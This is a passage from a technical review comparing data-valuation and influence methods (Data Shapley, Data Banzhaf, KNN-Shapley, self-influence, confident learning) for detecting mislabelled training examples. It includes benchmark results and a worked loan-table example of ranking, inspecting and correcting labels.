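Suppose randomness in training gives a network's accuracy a standard deviation of one percentage point. The difference in accuracy between a network trained with an example and one trained without it then has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If the average example adds 0.04 points, it would take about 1,250 repeats of the comparison to reduce the noise in the average difference to the size of the effect.

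Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, measured how much the random seed used in training changes the ranking of examples. They used 2,000 CIFAR-10 images with 10% of the labels flipped, drew 50,000 subsets for each method, and trained five networks on every subset with different seeds. This gave five versions of each score. The average rank correlation between versions was 0.001 for leave-one-out (LOO), 0.038 for Data Shapley and 0.856 for Data Banzhaf, so rerunning LOO or Data Shapley with a new seed would have produced an almost unrelated ranking.

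Data Banzhaf is stable partly because of its estimator. Every trained network contributes to the score of every image, whether or not its training subset included that image, so each score averages tens of thousands of networks. For Data Shapley, 50,000 subsets cover only about 25 random orders of 2,000 images. Wang and Jia also prove that Data Banzhaf tolerates the largest worst-case error in the utilities before two clearly different examples can swap places. It weights every subset equally, so a few bad measurements can't dominate the scores.

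The detection test uses neural networks on three image datasets and ten small tabular datasets, with 10% of the labels flipped in each. It flags the 10% of examples with the lowest values, so random scores would have an F1 of about 0.10.

| Data | Data Shapley | Data Banzhaf | LOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| CIFAR-10, cats and dogs | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
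| Ten tables, average | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.11 |

Data Shapley barely beat chance on the images but found about 40% of the errors in the tables, from 12% on the click dataset to 65% on the fraud dataset. Most of the tables had only a few hundred rows. One row in 200 changes a model more than one image in 2,000 does, and 100,000 samples cover 500 random orders of 200 rows but only 50 of 2,000 images.

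Data Shapley's weak results on images are weak evidence of how it will perform on a small table. A logistic regression fitted to convergence gives the same model every time for the same rows, so training adds no randomness and the only remaining error comes from sampling too few orderings of the rows.

### Nearest-neighbour surrogates

KNN-Shapley avoids both kinds of noise, and Wu and colleagues found it the best method on Ghorbani and Zou's spam and flower tests and on Fashion-MNIST. For spam they used the features supplied with the data instead of a pretrained network, so that test is the most useful of the three for tabular data, where pretrained features are rarely available. On Fashion-MNIST, LOO for the same nearest-neighbour classifier did about as well as checking examples in random order.

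Their proof shows why KNN-Shapley and leave-one-out (LOO) values differ so much. For any one validation example, every training example that shares its label gets a higher KNN-Shapley value than every training example that doesn't, regardless of their distances from the validation example. LOO guarantees this only among the K nearest neighbours. Averaging over many validation examples weakens the guarantee, because a training example can share its label with some of them and not others.

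Wu and colleagues also compare LOO and Data Shapley for stable learning algorithms, where changing one of n examples changes the loss by at most C/n. Two examples' LOO values can then differ by at most C/(n − 1). The limit for Data Shapley values is 1 + ln(n − 1) times as high, or about eight times as high with 1,000 examples. This leaves Data Shapley more room to separate good examples from bad ones but doesn't guarantee that it will.

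KNN-Shapley's success is weak evidence that Data Shapley would work on the user's own model. For a network with three hidden layers and 1,000 MNIST images, Wu and colleagues estimated the network's Data Shapley values with a slower algorithm that has a guaranteed error bound. These values had a rank correlation of 0.08 with KNN-Shapley and 0.02 with G-Shapley, the gradient-step version. The training set contained deliberately distorted images rather than flipped labels, and training randomness may have added noise to the reference values, so the agreement could be better on mislabelled data. But KNN-Shapley may well find wrong labels because they differ from those of neighbouring examples, whatever the mislabelled examples' value to the network.

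## When the ranking misleads

A label can be correct even when it differs from its neighbours' labels. Suppose 1,000 rows share the same features, and 990 belong to class A and 10 to class B. If annotators mislabel 2% of them, about 20 of the A rows will carry the label B, alongside the 10 genuine B rows. These 30 rows have the same features and the same label, so any method gives them the same score, apart from sampling noise. An inspector who checks all 30 finds about 20 errors, a precision of two-thirds. If annotators mislabel only 0.5%, there are about 5 errors among 15 such rows, and precision falls to one-third. No score can do better unless someone adds a column that separates the two classes.

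### Correct but rare rows

Rare rows usually have unusual features, which give them high leverage. Because self-influence includes leverage, it can rank a correctly labelled but unusual row above a mislabelled row in a crowded region of feature space. Training loss doesn't include leverage, but it also ranks the correctly labelled row high if the model gives its label a low probability.

Myrtakis and colleagues tested how well influence scores pick out both mislabelled and unusual examples. They computed influence with TracIn and used it to rank training examples in four ways. The first is self-influence, and the other three use a training example's influence on validation examples. Marginal influence sums it, average absolute influence averages its absolute value, and GD-class sums it within each class and keeps the smallest total. The models were neural networks, trained from scratch on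 three tabular datasets (Jannis, Forest Cover and Epsilon) and fine-tuned on three image datasets. In the main tests, 10% of the training examples had a planted problem, and each experiment ran with five random seeds.

| Planted problem | Result |
|---|---|
| Uniform label flips | Self-influence did best on both tables and images |
| Label flips in one class only | Self-influence did much worse, especially in networks trained from scratch |
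| Table rows from a class made rare | Self-influence and average absolute influence worked on Epsilon, but F1 was close to zero on Jannis and Forest Cover |
| Images from a different dataset | No ranking separated them from clean images |
| Images with altered brightness or added stripes | No ranking found them reliably |

Self-influence also did worse at low noise rates, in tests that ranged from 1% to 30% noise. This is expected from the example of the 1,000 identical rows, because there are then fewer errors to find among the same number of difficult correct rows. Marginal influence did worst overall because positive and negative influences cancelled out.

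The failure to find rare rows partly helps someone looking for wrong labels, because it means those rows didn't fill the top of the ranking. But this result depended on when the scores were computed. One of the networks, FT-Transformer, never learned the rare class, and its accuracy on those rows was zero on Jannis and Forest Cover and 0.5% on Epsilon. Using only the first of ten passes through the data, self-influence had an F1 of about 0.6 for rare rows on Forest Cover and found all of them on Jannis, where an inspector would have seen only rare rows at the top of the ranking. Myrtakis and colleagues planted one kind of problem at a time, so we can't tell how many wrong labels the rare rows would have displaced.

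In *Make Every Example Count*, Bejan, Sokolov and Filippova (2023) suspect that other kinds of outlier ranked above mislabelled examples in Natural Questions, a set of Google queries paired with answers from Wikipedia. They gave 10% of the questions wrong answers and ranked all the questions by self-influence. The top 20% of the ranking contained only 29% of the planted errors, not much more than the 20% expected by chance, but the top 30% contained 94%.

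Natural errors ranked even lower than planted ones. Experts had checked 205 of the original questions, and none of those with a wrong answer appeared in the top 20% of the ranking. The sample is small, but it suggests that a ranking should not be judged by planted errors alone. Deleting the top 10% reduced the share of test questions that the model answered exactly right from 59.1% to 58.5%. On TriviaQA, a cleaner set of quiz questions, the same deletion reduced it from 78.1% to 74.6%.

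Showing the inspector each row's residual and leverage separately can help distinguish wrong labels from correct but unusual rows. A large residual with ordinary leverage suggests a wrong label, because many similar rows disagree with it. High leverage means there are few similar rows to compare, so the inspector has to rely on outside knowledge. If most of the first 50 rows are correct but unusual, sorting by training loss is worth trying.

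It also helps to show the inspector why an example looks suspicious. *Interactive Label Cleaning with Example-based Explanations* (Teso et al., 2021) pairs each suspicious example with a counter-example and asks the inspector to check both. The counter-example is the training example whose influence most supports the model's doubt, chosen from those whose recorded label matches the model's prediction. If it looks nothing like the suspicious example, the model may lack relevant data. But Teso and colleagues warn that influential outliers often look unlike the examples they affect, so a poor match doesn't prove that the suspicious label is right.

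### Errors that the model learns

Suppose a table of 1,000 loans includes 100 from one branch. All 100 customers repaid, but the branch's staff recorded some of the loans as defaults. The table has a column for the branch, so the model learns to predict defaults for that branch as often as the staff recorded them.

| Share of the branch's labels that are wrong | Loss on a wrong label | Loss on a correct label | Squared residual, wrong label | Squared residual, correct label |
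|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.30 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.22 | 1.61 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 100% | 0 | – | 0 | – |

When 10% of the branch's labels are wrong, they stand out because they have higher loss than the correct ones. At 50%, wrong and correct labels have the same loss. At 80%, the correct labels have the higher loss, so an inspector would check the branch's 20 correct rows before any of its 80 errors. If the rows have the same leverage, self-influence ranks them by squared residual and fails in the same way. Yet the 80 errors are only 8% of the table, and random flips at that rate would be easy to find.

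When staff at one branch mislabel loans in the same way, scoring each row with models that never trained on it doesn't help, because those models learn the same error from the branch's other rows. Data Shapley can still work if the validation set includes correctly labelled loans from the branch, since the mislabelled rows then reduce accuracy. If the same staff labelled the validation set, the mislabelled rows increase measured accuracy and look valuable.

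In an extreme case, Myrtakis and colleagues imported images from a different dataset and gave them one of the existing labels, so a picture of clothing might carry the label of a handwritten digit. The fine-tuned network learned to predict the assigned labels with 100% accuracy, which may be why none of the rankings identified the imported images.

Real labelling errors tend to lie between random flips and this extreme. Pickler and colleagues tested the training loss on image datasets with natural errors, checking as many images as there were errors. On CIFAR-10 with labels from human annotators, 9% of them wrong, the loss missed 33.9% of the errors, compared with 9.0% for 20% uniform flips on the same images. On Food-101N, a set of food photographs with 18.5% of the labels wrong, it missed 43.8%. It missed 32.3% on Clothing1M, where 38.3% of the labels are wrong and checking at random would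 miss 61.7%. In the part of Clothing1M they used, one class has 149 correct labels and 1,185 wrong ones.

With more than two classes, the logit margin can expose some of these errors. It is the highest logit for any other label minus the logit for the recorded label. Suppose 20% of cats are labelled "dog", and the model gives a cat an 80% probability of "cat" and 20% of "dog". A cat labelled "dog" then has a loss of 1.61 and a margin of ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. A blurred but correctly labelled dog might get 15% for "dog" and at most 12% for each other class, which gives it a higher loss of 1.90 but a margin of only −0.22. Ranking by loss therefore puts the blurred dog above the mislabelled cat, while ranking by margin puts the cat first.

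When Pickler and colleagues tested pairflip noise on CIFAR-100, ranking by the margin instead of the loss reduced the share of missed errors from 49.3% to 29.6%. The margin gives the same order as the loss when there are only two classes, and it fails once the wrong label is more common than the right one.

The most dependable check is to draw a random sample from every branch, annotator or data source, regardless of the scores, and look for groups with many errors. If 10% of a group's labels are wrong, a random sample of 20 rows will contain no errors only 12% of the time, and if half are wrong, almost never. It can also be a warning sign when several top-ranked rows come from the same group and all turn out to be correct, because the group's other rows may be the mislabelled ones. Counter-examples would identify those rows directly.

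### Labels that the model has memorised

A flexible model can also memorise individual wrong labels. All the scores based on residuals then shrink, for both wrong and correct labels, so the ranking depends on tiny differences that may have little to do with whether a label is correct.

A practitioner can often tell from the training accuracy that a model has fitted wrong labels. If about 10% of the labels are probably wrong but the model agrees with 99% of the labels, it must have fitted most of the errors. A large gap between accuracy on the training set and on held-out data is another warning sign.

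One remedy is early stopping. Networks tend to learn patterns shared by many examples before they fit individual exceptions, so partway through training a model often predicts most correct labels well and still contradicts the wrong ones. Practitioners usually stop when validation accuracy peaks. Stopping earlier can make rare correct rows look mislabelled, because the model has not yet fitted those exceptions either, as the first-pass results on Jannis showed.

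The other common remedy is out-of-sample scoring, which Data-OOB also uses. Five-fold cross-validation divides the rows into five parts and scores each with a model trained on the other four.

Pickler and colleagues compared these approaches using small neural networks on seven tabular datasets with 20% uniform label flips. The table shows the percentage of errors missed when the rows are ranked by logit margin and 20% of them are checked.

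| Table | Final model | Out-of-sample models | Average over all passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiotocography | 45.7 | 42.4 | 31.1 |
| Credit Fraud | 13.6 | 35.9 | 11.5 |
| Human Activity | 31.8 | 25.7 | 7.7 |
| Letter | 8.3 | 16.0 | 3.2 |
| Mushroom | 2.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Satellite | 10.4 | 11.8 | 10.7 |
| Sensorless Drive | 0.6 | 19.0 | 0.6 |

Out-of-sample scoring helped on Cardiotocography, Human Activity and Mushroom, the three tables where Pickler and colleagues judged that the networks had memorised wrong labels. It did worse on the other four. Pickler and colleagues suggest this is because each model had less data to learn from, and because some models may be more confident than others, which makes their scores hard to combine into one ranking. Averaging over training did better than out-of-sample scoring on every table and needed only one training run. With the ordinary loss, averaging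 reduced the share of errors missed on Human Activity from 33.9% to 5.5%.

In another test, the stopping point was chosen using a few rows whose label status was known. On Human Activity, ranking by the final loss missed 32.7% of the errors. Choosing the stopping point with 1% of the training set, about 74 rows, reduced this to 9.7%, and using 5% reduced it to 4.7%. But a very small sample can lead to the wrong stopping point. On Mushroom, using 1% of the rows increased the errors missed from 2.5% to 9.7%.

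Data-OOB avoids one weakness of cross-validation because it averages out the differences between its hundreds of models. *Data-OOB* (2023) tested the method on twelve datasets, and it was better at finding wrong labels than Data Shapley, Beta Shapley and KNN-Shapley in almost every comparison.

For a linear model with squared error, out-of-sample scores need no extra fits. Dividing a row's residual by 1 − h, where h is the row's leverage, gives the residual it would have if the model had been fitted without it. The flipped point in the four-point dataset has a residual of −1.333 and a leverage of 1/3, which gives −2, exactly the residual after refitting without it. A memorised row with a residual of only 0.02 and a leverage of 0.98 has an out-of-sample residual of 1. A similar formula for logistic regression is only approximate.

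### Wrong labels in the validation set

Self-influence and representer weights don't use validation labels, although a practitioner may use those labels to choose the penalty or the stopping point. Data Shapley and influence on validation loss depend on the labels directly. Ghorbani and Zou treat this dependence as an advantage, because changing the validation set adapts the values to a new task. But if the validation set has wrong labels, training examples that lead the model to reproduce those errors gain value.

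Random errors do limited damage to Data Shapley. Suppose there are two classes and each validation label has a probability ν of being wrong, whatever the row's features. A model with true accuracy V then has an expected measured accuracy of

(1 − ν)V + ν(1 − V) = ν + (1 − 2ν)V.

The constant ν cancels out of every marginal contribution, and the rest is multiplied by 1 − 2ν. With 20% of the validation labels wrong, the expected values fall to 60% of what they would be with correct labels, but their order stays the same. The sampling noise doesn't shrink with them, so a practitioner needs about 2.8 times as many validation rows (1/0.6²) to get equally clear results.

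Influence on validation loss is more fragile. Suppose a logistic regression gives the true label of each validation row in some region a probability of 0.9, but 10% of those rows are mislabelled. The correctly labelled rows have residuals of 0.1, and the mislabelled rows have residuals of 0.9 in the opposite direction. These cancel on average, because 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.1 × 0.9, so the region contributes nothing to the validation gradient.

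This cancellation is likely when the training and validation sets contain the same kinds of error. Training stops where the average gradient on the noisy training labels is close to zero, apart from a term that balances the penalty. A validation set with the same noise has nearly the same average gradient, so the scores mostly reflect the penalty and chance differences between the two sets. With clean validation labels, the gradient points towards a model less distorted by the training errors.

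There is little direct evidence on how much wrong validation labels affect these rankings. Myrtakis and colleagues assume clean validation labels for the rankings that need them, and Ghorbani and Zou flipped only training labels in their tests. The closest evidence comes from George and colleagues, who found that tuning automatic cleaning on noisy validation sets brought no improvement, but they weren't testing Data Shapley. An experimenter could measure the effect by flipping a growing share of the validation labels and plotting a recovery curve for each share.

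Even with a clean validation set, the ranking can miss errors. Zhang and colleagues explain that a nearest-neighbour score detects a mislabelled row when some of that row's neighbours are in the validation set. If the validation set has no rows from a small branch, wrong labels in that branch will have little effect on the scores.

It therefore makes sense to inspect the validation set before scoring the training set. The validation set is usually smaller, and a model trained on the training set can rank validation rows by loss without having memorised their labels. It also helps to check a random sample from each group, since the model may have learned any errors that the two sets share. The practitioner can then split the validation set in half and score the training set with each half. If the two rankings disagree near the top, the validation set is too small or too noisy to rely on.

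### Rankings that change between runs

Training a neural network twice on the same data can produce different rankings. Karthikeyan and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, measured this with small networks trained on 1,000 images to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s. They changed the starting parameters, the order of the data or the batch size (how many examples each training step uses), then compared the influence of every training image on each of 200 test images between runs.

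The table gives the average rank correlations. In the last two columns, both the starting parameters and the data order changed.

| Score | New start | New order | New batch size | Both changed, single models | Both changed, averages of 20 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out (LOO) | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Influence functions | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| TracIn | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
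| Representer points | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.995 |

Influence functions produced almost unrelated rankings when the model was trained from different starting points, even with an exactly inverted Hessian. Representer points were much more stable, but changing the starting point still replaced over a third of the examples in the top 10% of their ranking.

Averaging over several models works when the individual rankings have something in common. If two single runs have a correlation of r, and their errors are independent and of similar size, averages over m runs should have a correlation of about

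mr / (1 + (m − 1)r).

Averaging five runs raises 0.75 to 0.94, but averaging even 20 runs raises 0.01 to only 0.17. Averaging didn't improve influence functions at all, possibly because a few extreme scores dominated the averages. Karthikeyan and Søgaard found that small changes in damping altered these scores considerably. Averaging each example's rank instead of its score would limit the effect of extreme values.

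Self-influence has turned out to be much steadier than the influence on test images measured in earlier work. Bejan and colleagues changed the starting parameters, data order and batch size together for two language models. The rank correlations for self-influence were between 0.73 and 0.95, although the share of the top 10% that stayed the same ranged from 41% to 88%. Changing the model itself had a larger effect. The correlation between a network with 220 million parameters and one with 770 million was 0.43 to 0.63, depending on which layers they used. The last layers were the most stable across reruns of the question-answering model but the least stable when its size changed.

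Wrong labels may make influence estimates less stable. Teso and colleagues report that label noise severely distorts the Hessian of a neural network. They replace it with the Fisher information matrix, which never has negative curvature and averages over the labels the model predicts instead of using the recorded ones. In logistic regression the two matrices are identical, so this problem doesn't arise.

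An average over training runs can also hide how consistently an example affects accuracy. *f-INE* compares an example whose removal always raises accuracy by 0.1 points with another whose removal raises it by 1 point in one run out of ten. Both have the same average effect, but someone who retrains once will probably benefit only from removing the first. The paper's method collects gradient products during a single training run and compares their whole distributions with and without the example. In a test on a language model with deliberately biased training examples, its scores varied 64% less between runs than those of LESS, a variant of TracIn.

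More stable scores don't necessarily find more errors. Sorting a table by row number, for example, would be perfectly stable but find no more errors than chance. The method in *f-INE* was only as good as TracIn at finding mislabelled digits. In Karthikeyan and Søgaard's experiments, representer points were among the most stable scores but failed to identify deliberately corrupted examples in one of two datasets.

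Data Shapley rankings also vary because the method samples random orders of the examples. *Probably Approximate Shapley Fairness with Applications in Machine Learning* (2022) points out that underestimating a value can make a correct example look mislabelled, while overestimating one can hide an error. With the same budget of 20,000 evaluations, the paper's own estimator found wrong labels better than other estimators of the same values. A poor detection result can therefore come from the estimator rather than from Data Shapley itself.

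Before inspection starts, it is worth computing the ranking with three to five random seeds and comparing the top rows from each, as many as the inspector has time to check. If these lists differ substantially, it is reasonable to average the ranks. Changing the seed is uninformative for a penalised logistic regression fitted to convergence, but refitting the model on several random 90% samples of the rows shows how much the ranking depends on which rows are in the table.

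## Choosing a score and checking a dataset

Suppose a lender has a table of 10,000 past loans, each with 50 numerical features and a label, "repaid" or "default". About 5% of the labels are wrong, and an inspector has time to check 800 rows. Checking rows at random would find about 40 of the roughly 500 errors, while a perfect ranking would find all of them. The lender also has 1,000 held-out loans with about the same share of wrong labels.

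### What each score costs

The table's figures are for a logistic regression with an L2 penalty, assumed to take ten milliseconds to fit. Data Shapley uses 300 random orders without truncation, and KNN-Shapley uses the 1,000 held-out loans for validation.

| Score | Work for the loans | Time | Effect of doubling the rows | Effect of doubling the features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | One fit | 0.01 s | 2 times as long | 4 times |
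| Representer weights | One fit with an L2 penalty | 0.01 s | 2 times | 4 times |
| Self-influence | One fit and a 50-by-50 inverse | Under 0.1 s | 2 times | 4 times |
| KNN-Shapley | 1,000 sorts of 10,000 distances | A few seconds | Slightly over 2 times | Up to 2 times |
| Leave-one-out (LOO) | 10,001 fits | 100 s | 4 times | 4 times |
| Data Shapley | 3 million fits | 8 hours | 4 times | 4 times |

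For self-influence, building the Hessian takes about 25 million operations (10,000 × 50²), inverting it takes about 125,000 (50³), and computing the leverage of every row takes about another 25 million. For KNN-Shapley, computing the distances takes about 500 million operations and sorting takes about 130 million.

Doubling the rows makes Data Shapley take four times as long, because it doubles both the number of fits and the time each one takes. Stopping each order after the first tenth of the rows would cut the time to under an hour. But 300 orders may be too few for 10,000 rows, because the average row contributes about a tenth as much as it would in a table of 1,000.

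### What each score needs

| Score | Differentiable model | Exact optimum | L2 penalty | Clean validation set | Repeated retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-influence | Yes, twice | In theory, though damping helps | No, but it makes the Hessian easier to invert | No | No |
| Influence on validation loss | Yes, twice | In theory, though damping helps | No, but it makes the Hessian easier to invert | Yes | No |
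| Representer weights | Yes, once | For explaining predictions, not for ranking rows | Yes | No | No |
| Data Shapley | No | No | No | Yes, though it tolerates some random errors | Yes |
| KNN-Shapley | No | No | No | Yes, though it tolerates some random errors | No |
| Training loss | No | No | No | No | No |

The validation set is the biggest obstacle for the lender. Checking all 1,000 held-out labels would exceed the inspector's budget. Checking 300 would use over a third of it and correct only about 15 labels, none of them in the training set. Unless the lender already has trusted labels, self-influence and training loss are more practical.

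If trusted labels exist, KNN-Shapley can use them with little computation. The lender would first have to put the columns on a common scale, or a loan amount in pounds would outweigh an interest rate in the distance calculation.

Running Data Shapley on the lender's own model is more realistic when there are only a few hundred rows, the model trains quickly and the validation labels are trusted. The user can also choose what to measure. George and colleagues suggest a utility that reflects predictions for an under-represented group, so that the values show which rows help or harm that group.

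Self-influence is most likely to beat the training loss when many feature values are rare, as in the Enron emails, so it is less promising for the lender's 50 numerical columns.

The original forms of self-influence and representer weights don't work on boosted trees. If a boosted model takes one second to fit, 3 million fits would take 35 days. The versions adapted for trees differ greatly in speed. According to Brophy and colleagues, scoring every row for one prediction takes on the order of Tn operations with BoostIn and Tn³ with LeafInfluence, where T is the number of trees and n the number of rows. With 100 trees and 10,000 loans, that is about a million operations for BoostIn and 100 trillion for LeafInfluence.

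### Simpler detectors

Many detectors need only the predictions that a model makes during ordinary training. In their 2025 benchmark, Pickler and colleagues describe such detectors by three choices:

- **Gathering:** in-sample predictions come from a model trained on every row, and out-of-sample predictions come from cross-validation.
- **Disagreement:** the detector compares a prediction with the recorded label, using the loss, the logit margin or simply whether the predicted class differs.
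- **Aggregation:** the detector uses only the last pass through the data or combines all the passes.

The training-loss baseline scores each row by its loss on in-sample predictions from the last training pass. The most reliable combination in the benchmark also uses in-sample predictions, but it averages each row's probabilities over all passes and computes the logit margin from those averages. It ranked near the top in all 17 tests on images and tables.

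Averaging probabilities can rank rows differently from averaging losses. Suppose a model gives one row's recorded label a probability of 1% in the first pass and 99% in the second, and gives another row's label 20% both times. The first row looks more suspicious by average loss (2.31 against 1.61), but the second looks more suspicious by average probability (20% against 50%). Averaging probabilities limits the effect of one very bad prediction early in training.

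The table compares four detectors by the percentage of errors they missed on the seven tabular datasets with 20% uniform label flips. Confident learning uses cross-validation.

| Table | Average probabilities, logit margin | Average loss | Final loss | Confident learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiotocography | 30.6 | 32.1 | 45.4 | 40.7 |
| Credit Fraud | 11.5 | 11.6 | 13.6 | 35.9 |
| Human Activity | 8.3 | 5.5 | 33.9 | 25.6 |
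| Letter | 3.7 | 3.4 | 9.1 | 15.8 |
| Mushroom | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| Satellite | 10.7 | 10.3 | 10.5 | 11.7 |
| Sensorless Drive | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 19.1 |
| Average | 9.4 | 9.1 | 16.5 | 21.5 |

On these tables, nearly all the improvement over the final loss came from averaging over training. The average loss did slightly better than the recommended combination, which was best or tied for best on only two of the seven tables. CTRL, a more elaborate detector that clusters the rows by how their losses change during training, had the lowest miss rate on four tables but did badly on some of the image datasets.

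For the lender's logistic regression, the recommended combination offers little beyond the ordinary training loss. With two classes, the logit margin ranks examples in the same order as the loss. A penalised model with 50 features can't memorise many of 10,000 labels, so there is little memorisation for averaging over training to correct.

Pickler and colleagues didn't test influence functions, representer points or Data Shapley, but their final-loss column is a rough guide to how well representer weights fitted to the recorded labels would work. On a network that memorises wrong labels, those weights would therefore probably do worse than loss averaged over training.

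The benchmark by George and colleagues comes closer to a direct comparison. It tested self-influence and a representer score on linear models, alongside training loss, confident learning and several other detectors, using nine tabular and ten text datasets. Many of the wrong labels came from imperfect labelling rules, which produce more realistic errors than uniform flips. Correcting the 10% of rows that a detector ranked as most suspect and then retraining usually gave a lower test loss than doing the same with a random 10%.

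No detector was clearly best. The most consistent was AGRA, which compares the gradient of each example's loss with the average gradient of a batch of other examples, and flags the example if the two point in different directions. But the results for different detectors overlapped heavily, and George and colleagues couldn't tune every method carefully. The benchmark gives no strong reason to prefer either self-influence or the training loss.

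Averaging over training also works for boosted trees, because each new tree produces a new set of predictions. George and colleagues' library can add up a row's margins over all the trees. *Improving Data Quality with Training Dynamics of Gradient Boosting Decision Trees* (Ponti, Oliveira and colleagues, 2022) also scores rows by how a boosted model behaves on them during training. On mostly tabular data, these scores did better overall than confident learning, simple heuristics and a boosting algorithm designed to resist label noise.

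### Confident learning

Confident learning estimates how many labels are wrong in each class, then flags that many rows. It usually starts from cross-validated probabilities.

Suppose 9,000 of the loans are labelled "repaid" and 1,000 are labelled "default". The method sets the threshold for each class to the average probability that the model gives that class among rows with that label. Say the thresholds are 0.95 for "repaid" and 0.60 for "default". A loan labelled "repaid" with a 70% probability of default passes the threshold for "default", so it counts as a likely error. A loan labelled "default" with a 90% probability of "repaid" passes neither threshold, so the method leaves it out of the count. A rule that flags every row whose predicted class differs from its label would flag both loans.

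The counts might look like this:

| Recorded label | Likely repaid | Likely default | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaid (9,000) | 7,600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Default (1,000) | 80 | 720 | 200 |

The method then scales the counts up to include the rows it left out. Of the 8,000 counted loans labelled "repaid", 400 (5%) are likely errors, which gives an estimated 450 errors among all 9,000. Of the 800 counted loans labelled "default", 80 (10%) are likely errors, which gives an estimated 100 among all 1,000. The estimated total is 550 errors.

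One variant, prune by class, flags the 450 "repaid" loans and the 100 "default" loans whose recorded labels have the lowest probabilities. Another, prune by noise rate, ranks loans by the probability of the suspected class minus that of the recorded class. With two classes, both flag the same loans, apart from ties.

Within a class, the prune-by-class method ranks rows in the same order as out-of-sample loss does, so it mainly adds an estimate of the number of errors and a division of the inspector's time between classes. An inspector with 800 checks could keep the same proportions and check about 655 "repaid" loans and 145 "default" loans.

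Confident learning sets its own number of rows to flag, so a test with a fixed number of checks may put it at a disadvantage. Pickler and colleagues therefore also compared methods on images by having each flag as many rows as confident learning did. The average-probability method still missed fewer errors. They also found that cross-validation didn't consistently improve confident learning, so the extra fits may not be worthwhile.

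### What influence scores add

The training loss can show that a row looks wrong, but you need a method such as influence functions or representer values to see which predictions the row affects. appliedAI, a German AI organisation, suggests using influence functions to decide which labels to fix first, starting with the training rows that contribute most to wrong predictions.

Suppose the model confidently predicts default for 20 held-out loans labelled "repaid". The inspector first confirms that those 20 labels are right, which takes far less time than cleaning the whole validation set. The lender then computes each training row's influence on the loss for each of the 20 loans, using about 500,000 multiplications per loan. Training rows that raise the loss on several of the 20 go to the top of the inspector's list.

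The same calculation can show whether a statistical conclusion depends on a few rows. In research described by appliedAI, removing less than 1% of the rows from real datasets reversed the sign of a regression coefficient. If the lender wants to know whether a feature raises the risk of default, the rows whose removal could reverse the answer are worth checking, even if their training loss is ordinary.

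There is some evidence that tracing influence also helps find more errors. Teso and colleagues tested their counter-examples by flipping 20% of the labels in five datasets, including income records and breast-cancer measurements, and feeding the examples to a model one at a time. Checking each suspicious new example together with its counter-example corrected 33% to 80% more labels than checking the new example alone, and produced more accurate models.

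Part of that gain must come from checking two labels at a time instead of one. Choosing the nearest neighbour as the second example is a fairer comparison, since the inspector then also checks two. Choosing the second example by influence still gave more accurate models, even on the income data, where both methods corrected the same number of labels.

If the lender only wants to find as many errors as possible in the loan table, neither representer weights nor Data Shapley has a clear advantage over simpler detectors. Self-influence takes so little extra time that the lender can test it.

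### Preparing the model and testing the scores

The lender first puts the 50 columns on a common scale and chooses the L2 penalty by cross-validation. All of these scores are less reliable when the model predicts poorly. George and colleagues found that detectors worked better on datasets where the model classified better. Linear models on transformed features usually gave better results than boosted trees, and using one model for detection and another for the final predictions had no clear benefit.

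If the relationship between the features and the label is curved, the lender can replace the 50 features with, say, 500 transformed ones. Building the Hessian then requires 2.5 billion operations, which still takes only a few seconds.

The inspector spends the first 100 checks on random rows. About five will be wrong, which gives a plausible range of roughly 2% to 11% for the noise rate, narrow enough to distinguish 5% from 30%. These rows also show what kinds of mistake people made. Mixing them with suspicious rows keeps the inspector from assuming that every label on the list is wrong.

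That leaves 700 checks for the ranking. To choose a score, the lender copies the table and flips the labels of 200 random rows in the copy. About ten of those labels were already wrong, so flipping corrects them, and the copy has about 680 errors. The lender refits the model on the copy, ranks the rows by each score and counts how many of the 200 flipped rows appear in the first 700.

Suppose self-influence ranks 150 of the flipped rows in the first 700 and training loss ranks 144 there. If 13 of those rows appear only in the self-influence list and 7 only in the training-loss list, the difference is weak evidence that self-influence is better, because a fair coin would split 20 tosses at least that unevenly about a quarter of the time. Repeating the test with five new sets of flips takes less than a second to compute. If self-influence doesn't consistently find more flipped rows, training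 loss is the simpler choice.

Random flips are only a rough guide to real mistakes, so a second copy of the data should contain the kinds of error found in the random sample, such as 200 defaults recorded as repaid at two branches. If the scores detect random flips well but these errors poorly, the inspector should spend more time on random checks within branches.

George and colleagues also describe a way to set a cut-off using planted errors. The user assigns some random rows to an invented extra class, so their labels are certainly wrong, and checks how they score. Other rows with similar scores are suspicious. This works only if real errors score like the planted ones.

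Software exists for most of these steps. OpenDataVal, a library by Jiang and colleagues, can deliberately flip labels, compute Data Shapley scores and test how well the scores find the flipped labels. It accepts scikit-learn models.

### Inspecting, correcting and stopping

The lender computes the final ranking on the original table, without the planted flips. The inspector then checks 100 rows at a time. After each batch, the lender corrects the labels, refits the model and ranks the unchecked rows again. Refitting and ranking take less than a second with logistic regression, and each correction improves the data used to rank the remaining rows. Rows that the inspector has confirmed must stay off the list, or correct but unusual loans will keep returning to the top.

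If the inspector is sure that a label is wrong, correcting it is better than deleting the row. In experiments by Teso and colleagues, correcting the earlier examples chosen by influence gave better models than dropping them. If both labels are plausible, it is better to leave the row alone. Deleting a row makes sense when its features are corrupt or it doesn't belong in the table.

Counting the flagged rows from each class also helps. George and colleagues found that detectors usually removed too many rows from the smaller class. If most of the flagged loans are labelled "default" but those labels turn out to be correct, the lender can rank the loans in each class separately and divide the checks between the classes.

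The batches might go like this:

| Batch of 100 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 80 | 65 | 50 | 38 | 27 | 18 | 12 |

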